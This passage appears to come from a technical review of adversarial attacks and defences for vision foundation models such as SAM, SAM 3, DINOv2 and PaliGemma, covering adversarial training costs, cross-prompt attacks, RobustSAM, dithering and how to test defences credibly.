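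Each PGD step takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to get the gradient. Ten steps add ten such pairs to the one that each update already needs, so training takes about 11 times as much compute as usual. CLIP took about 256,000 GPU-hours to train, and would take about 2.8 million with a ten-step attack.

The task is also harder for the network, because it must classify every image within the budget correctly. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives this as the likely reason adversarial training needs much larger networks. It also found that the training is sensitive to its settings. Adversarially trained with the heavy data augmentation common in ordinary training, a small transformer called XCiT-S12 correctly classified 28.70% of attacked images and 71.68% of clean images, compared with 80.53% of clean images after ordinary training. An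 improved recipe with weaker augmentation raised accuracy on attacked images to 41.78%, and a larger version of the network reached 45.24%.

Adversarial training does not always lower clean accuracy. In *RobustART* (2021), it raised one vision transformer's clean accuracy from 66.7% to 70.0% and its accuracy under the weakest attacks from 22.3% to 51.7%. It also made the model more robust to noise and blur. The original model was not very accurate, however, so the adversarial images may have helped partly by adding variety to the training data.

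### What very large models have achieved

Most early work on adversarial training used small networks and small images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied it to giant vision transformers and about a billion images from the web. Their largest model classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and 71.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. It therefore kept about 85% of its correct answers under attack, whereas an ordinary model would keep almost none. They report that its accuracy under AutoAttack beat the previous record by 11.4 percentage points.

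Two changes reduced the compute needed for training. The first was to use two or three attack steps instead of ten, so each update took three or four pairs of forward and backward passes. The second was to train mostly on small images, with 5.12 billion training examples at 84 × 84 pixels and only 6.4 million at 336 × 336. The model cuts an image into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 36 patches at the low resolution and 576 at the high one.

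SAM processes 4,096 patches per image, more than 100 times as many as the tiny images contain. A classifier can recognise a dog in a thumbnail, but a segmenter needs fine detail to trace the dog's outline, so SAM would probably benefit less from this shortcut.

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports a similar score of 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, using artificial images as extra training data. The training loss tended to fluctuate, which led the model to overfit to the attacks, and the researchers had to find ways to control this. Both results are for classification. They make it likely that adversarial training could strengthen a large segmentation model, but they don't show how much accuracy its masks would lose.

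### The attack in Robust SAM

*Robust SAM* presents an attack on SAM and a low-compute defence that uses the attack's images for training. The paper reports that perturbations computed for a click often fail when the user draws a box, and vice versa. Its cross-prompt attack therefore targets the image features that matter for both.

The researchers set one of the encoder's 256 feature channels at a time to zero and measured how much the mask changed, with a click and then with a box. They listed the five most influential channels for each type of prompt and kept the set $C$ of channels that appeared on both lists. If $f_i$ is channel $i$, the attack pushes these channels towards their own negatives:

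$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i\in C}\big\|f_i(x+\delta)+f_i(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Where a channel has a value of 3, for example, the attack aims for −3.

An attack counted as successful only if the IoU with SAM's original mask fell below 0.5 for both a click prompt and a box prompt. With a large perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 75.6% of SA-1B images, compared with 44.5% for an attack aimed at boxes and 3.3% for one aimed at clicks. At the usual budget of 8/255, it succeeded on 36.2%. Against SAM 2, it succeeded 36.9% of the time at the larger budget.

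Stronger attacks exist, such as Croce and Hein's, which disturbs all the encoder's features instead of at most five channels. Wang and colleagues, who developed Universal Concept Disruption, adapted the cross-prompt attack to SAM 3. The adapted attack lowered the average AP only to 47.54, whereas GRAT lowered it much further. A model trained to withstand the cross-prompt attack may therefore still be vulnerable to others.

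### Adjusting 512 numbers

The defence in *Robust SAM* changes very little of the model. It works on the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder, which contain about 600,000 of SAM's 94 million parameters. The researchers write the weights of each layer as a product of three matrices, a step called singular value decomposition:

$$W=U\,P\,V^{T}$$

The columns of $V$ are patterns that the layer detects in its input, and the columns of $U$ are the patterns it produces in response. The entries of the diagonal matrix $P$ set the strength of each response. The researchers kept $U$ and $V$ fixed and trained only the 512 diagonal entries of $P$. The tuned layer can strengthen or weaken its existing responses, for example by turning down one that mostly carries the perturbation, but it can't learn new ones.

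These numbers were trained on attacked images from VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The table compares the mIoU scores of the tuned model, RobustSAM, with those of the original. The last two columns are for images altered with the cross-prompt attack.

| Images | Clean, click: SAM | Clean, click: RobustSAM | Clean, box: SAM | Clean, box: RobustSAM | Attacked: SAM | Attacked: RobustSAM |
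|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 53.5% | 71.3% | 87.1% | 80.9% | 6.4% | 35.0% |
| COCO | 38.1% | 54.8% | 78.8% | 64.2% | 5.9% | 29.6% |
| SA-1B | 32.0% | 28.7% | 94.0% | 74.0% | 8.1% | 36.0% |

The defence recovered a good deal of accuracy under attack, but RobustSAM still does far worse on attacked images than on clean ones with box prompts. The defence also lowered accuracy with box prompts on clean SA-1B images by 20 points, although the paper describes SAM's original performance as maximally maintained.

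The improvement with clicks on clean VOC and COCO images needs another explanation, since those images contain no attack. A click can refer to an object or just a part of it, and training on VOC masks probably taught the model to outline the whole labelled object. This may also account for some of the gain on attacked images. Tuning the same 512 numbers on clean VOC images and then attacking the model would test this.

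Changing more of the model did more harm. Tuning almost all of SAM's weights on the attacked images cut its score on clean SA-1B images with box prompts to 8.6%. LoRA left that score at 58.0%, although it beat RobustSAM on SA-1B images altered by the two simpler attacks. Restricting what training can change therefore seems to protect SAM's original abilities.

This procedure takes much less compute than adversarial training because it uses a fixed set of attacked images instead of computing a new attack after every update. Relying on a fixed set is also its main weakness. *Robust SAM* reports no test in which the attacker recomputes the perturbation on the tuned weights. Anyone who has those weights can run PGD through them as easily as through the original SAM's, so RobustSAM may score much lower than 36.0% against such an attacker.

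### ASAM improves ordinary accuracy

*ASAM* (Li, Xiao and Tang, 2024), short for "adversarial SAM", has a different purpose from such defences, despite its name. It used an image generator to turn 1% of the SA-1B photographs into realistic variations that would be difficult for SAM. The changes resemble natural variation rather than being limited to a small amount per pixel, and the original masks remain correct.

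Li and colleagues then tuned a small part of SAM on these images. Their published code stores the tuned weights in a decoder checkpoint, so the image encoder apparently stays as Meta released it. The tuning takes little compute, requiring eight graphics cards according to *ASAM* (2024), the project page of vivo, the phone company where they work.

Li and colleagues evaluated ASAM for ordinary accuracy on 14 segmentation datasets. The further experiments listed in their supplement cover other SAM-based models, encoder sizes and amounts of training data, but no attacks. ASAM's results are therefore not evidence that it resists adversarial examples. If ASAM leaves SAM's encoder unchanged, an attack on the encoder alone would corrupt both models' image features in exactly the same way.

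### Dithering the image before the model receives it

A company that uses a public encoder may be unable to retrain it, so it may prefer to clean up each image before encoding it. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique that imitates many shades with only a few.

The program goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounding each colour value to the nearest of $K$ levels and passing the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed. With three levels, the permitted values are 0, 128 and 255. Suppose two adjacent pixels both have a red value of 70. The program rounds the first to 128, which is 58 too high, and subtracts 7/16 of this error, about 25, from the second. The second value is now 45, which rounds to 0. The pair averages 64, close to the original 70.

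If an attacker had raised both values to 73, the same steps would again give 128 and 0. Dithering erases many small changes this way, but the leftover errors can still alter later pixels. Belousov and colleagues also tried blurring the dithered image to smooth out its dots.

The tests of the defence used the smallest DINOv2 model and a perturbation budget of 3/255. The table shows classification accuracy and segmentation mIoU. SIA, which uses varied transformations, is the hardest of the three attacks to stop by processing the image. Diffusion denoising uses an image generator to remove the perturbation.

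| Treatment | Classification, clean | PGD | SIA | Segmentation, clean | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 79.3% | 21.3% |
| Mirroring | 94.8% | 31.5% | 1.2% | 79.1% | 23.4% |
| JPEG compression | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% | 78.6% | 25.6% |
| Blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 71.2% | 57.5% |
| Strong diffusion denoising | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 73.0% | 60.8% |
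| Dithering, 3 levels, and blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% |

Mirroring and JPEG compression barely reduce clean accuracy but fail against SIA. Dithering with blur does best against SIA, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points in classification and 7 in segmentation. Much of the benefit comes from the blur. Blur alone does nearly as well against PGD but is about 10 points worse against SIA in classification.

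The number of levels has to suit the task. Without blur, DINOv2 classified only 27.5% of clean images correctly at two levels, while at 20 levels the perturbation remained and accuracy under SIA was 0.7%.

Larger encoders performed better on dithered images. In image search with three levels and no blur, the smallest DINOv2 scored 72.0% under SIA, while a version with 300 million parameters scored 88.9%, almost the same as its normal score on clean images. Without the defence, every version scored below 2% under attack, regardless of size.

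The defence also protected PaliGemma's answers and captions. The table compares the unprotected model with one that receives images dithered to three levels. SPICE measures how well the content of a caption matches captions written by people.

| Task | Unprotected, clean | Unprotected, SIA | Dithered, clean | Dithered, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 95.9% | 71.0% | 92.3% | 88.3% |
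| Counting questions | 72.7% | 32.4% | 62.9% | 55.9% |
| Other questions | 77.1% | 32.7% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Captions, SPICE | 24.9 | 5.8 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The loss in performance is larger here. Dithering lowered the caption score on clean images by almost a quarter and the score on counting questions by about 10 points, probably because counting depends on details that three levels of colour can't preserve.

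### An attacker who expects the dithering

Dithering makes the attacker's gradient useless, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The standard workaround is the straight-through estimator, in which the attacker rounds the image in the forward pass but computes the backward pass as if rounding changed nothing. This gives an approximate gradient.

Belousov and colleagues tested attackers who did this with 3 to 15 levels, either at every step or at a random half of the steps, and reported results for the most damaging combination. With three-level dithering and blur, classification accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%, and the segmentation score from 64.6% to 63.2%. The informed attack was more effective without the blur, reducing accuracy with four-level dithering from 55.4% to 45.9%.

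They conclude that the defence withstands an adaptive attack, but as they describe it, the attack was not fully adaptive because the attacker imitates the rounding but not the blur. A blur is a weighted average of nearby pixels, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient and treat it as another layer of the network. DINOv2 protected only by a blur kept 67.4% accuracy against this attack, but an attacker who included the blur in the calculation would probably do much better.

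Other results also suggest that the attack was poorly optimised. When the attacker rounded at every step, even the undefended model classified 91.6% of the images correctly, compared with 0.4% under the ordinary attack, so half of the combinations were very weak attacks. When the attacker rounded to three levels half the time, exactly as the defence did, accuracy with dithering and blur was 81.0%, higher than against an attacker who ignored the defence.

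The informed tests used only DINOv2, so there is no comparable result for PaliGemma. Belousov and colleagues also did not test SAM, where blur could do more harm because it softens the edges that a mask has to follow.

### Defences tried on SAM 3

Wang and colleagues tested two defences against Universal Concept Disruption on photographs. The first, prompt ensembling, prompts SAM 3 for the same object with four phrases: "dog", "a photo of dog", "all dog" and "the visible dog". The software merges the results and keeps a mask only if its average score is above the usual threshold.

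For the other defence, they kept the image and text encoders fixed and fine-tuned SAM 3's output head, including the layers that compute the presence score, on clean and attacked images. They then tested the tuned model against the original pattern and a new one they trained on the tuned model. The table gives the average mask AP.

| Defence | Clean images | Original pattern | Retrained pattern |
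|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 18.73 | – |
| Prompt ensembling | 16.55 | 2.03 | not reported |
| Fine-tuned output head | 60.62 | 20.84 | 32.28 |

Prompt ensembling severely reduces the model's accuracy even without an attack. SAM 3 is designed for short noun phrases, so the odder phrasings may receive low scores and pull the average below the threshold. Suppose a dog scores 0.86 for "dog" but 0.35 for each of the other three phrasings. The average is 0.48, so the software discards a correct mask. Wang and colleagues note that the attack causes a smaller drop with the ensemble, but this is only because the ensemble has so little accuracy to begin with. Proportionally, the attack did more damage to the ensemble, removing 88% of its AP compared with 68% of the undefended model's.

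Fine-tuning the head did not lower AP on clean images, but it raised AP by only 2 points against the pattern used in training. On cgF1, which also penalises SAM 3 for finding objects that aren't there, the tuned model scored lower under the original pattern than the undefended one (17.21 versus 20.49). The likely reason is that the pattern corrupts the features in the encoder, and the head can't recover the lost information.

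The tuned model's score of 32.28 against the retrained pattern reflects a weak attack, as did MobileSAM's higher score at a larger budget. The attacker could have reused the original pattern, which is within the same budget, and held the score to 20.84. The tuned model's true score against an informed attacker is therefore at most 20.84 and may be much lower. The attacker trains on different images from those in the test and optimises a loss instead of AP, which could explain some of the 11-point gap, but a gap this large suggests that the search ended too early. Universal Concept Disruption normally uses only about 200 updates. A better test would start from the original pattern, train for longer and report the lower score.

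For video, Wang and colleagues tried temporal filtering, which keeps an object's mask only if the median of its recent scores is above the threshold and the mask overlaps enough with the last accepted one. They repeated their earlier video test, which scores only the clean frames that follow the altered ones.

| Altered frames | No filter, clean video | No filter, attacked | Filter, clean video | Filter, attacked |
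|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.45 | 43.45 | 31.44 | 28.90 |
| 7 | 48.26 | 42.95 | 31.41 | 30.86 |
| 14 | 53.94 | 43.58 | 38.32 | 37.21 |

With the filter, SAM 3 performs almost the same on attacked video as on clean video. But the filter discards so many correct masks that SAM 3 performs worse on clean video with it than on attacked video without it.

Tests of defences against AdvPCS were no more encouraging. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* reports tests of adding simulated splashes or changing the colour saturation before SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 process an image. The strongest changes lowered the mIoU on clean images from about 70% to 40%, while the score on attacked images stayed below 15%. Pruning, which removes part of the network's weights, eventually destroyed accuracy on clean images without restoring it on attacked ones. Splashes and altered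 colours were unlikely defences to begin with, so these results are weak evidence about blur or dithering, which might do better.

### What a credible test requires

A defence must be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and has tuned the attack to it. The attacker must compute gradients through the whole system, including any blur, crop or vote, and approximate them only where no exact gradient exists. If the defence changes the model's weights, as *Robust SAM* does, the attacker must rerun the attack on the new weights.

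Evaluators must also check that the attack works. It should defeat the undefended model, and a larger perturbation budget or more steps should never make it weaker. With an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall almost to zero, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. Evaluators should keep every perturbation they compute and report the defence's lowest score under any attack. Perturbations computed on another model also help, because they can succeed where a misleading gradient makes a direct attack fail.

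For SAM, the test also has to cover clicks, boxes and, with SAM 3, phrases, because an attack that fails with one type of prompt may succeed with another. It should report clean accuracy alongside every score under attack. Otherwise, prompt ensembling could look like a defence simply because its clean accuracy is already so low that an attack can't reduce it much.

### Can one hardened encoder protect the models built on it?

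The case for hardening a shared encoder is strongest when customers leave it frozen. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $g$ the customer's output layer, and $g$ never magnifies a difference in its input by more than a factor of $M$, then

$$\big\|g(\phi(x+\delta))-g(\phi(x))\big\|\;\le\;M\,\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big\|$$

If an attack can move the encoder's features by at most 0.1, and the output layer amplifies that change by at most a factor of $M = 5$, the output can move by at most 0.5, whatever the task. An encoder with stable features would give some protection to a classifier, a segmenter and a search engine at once. The protection is weaker if the output layer is very sensitive, or if two classes are so close that a small shift is enough to change which one is predicted.

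Adversarial training on labels does not guarantee stable features. It trains a classifier to keep labelling a dog correctly, but the features could still change in ways that distort the dog's outline without changing the label. Jia and colleagues cite studies in which a hardened encoder protected the classifiers that used it, but the published work on SAM does not show whether segmenters would also be protected.

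Where a defence acts within the model also matters. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* presents an attack that uses only SAM's encoder, and calls more robust foundation models an urgent need. Hardening the decoder or output head, which customers often replace anyway, would not stop such an attack from corrupting the encoder's features. RobustSAM changes the encoder, so a customer who kept the encoder's last layers would at least receive those changes.

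Fine-tuning a hardened encoder could then weaken its protection. Attacks built on public encoders still worked after LoRA fine-tuning but often failed after full retraining. Robustness might similarly last through light fine-tuning and fade as the weights change more. It could also disappear sooner, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train for it. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning a hardened encoder and an ordinary one with each method, then attacking each resulting system using its own weights.

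Existing systems are harder to protect. PaliGemma's language model was trained on the features of one image encoder, and Belousov and colleagues point out that hardening that encoder would mean retraining the whole system. An operator can dither images before they reach the encoder without changing any weights, but this would reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.
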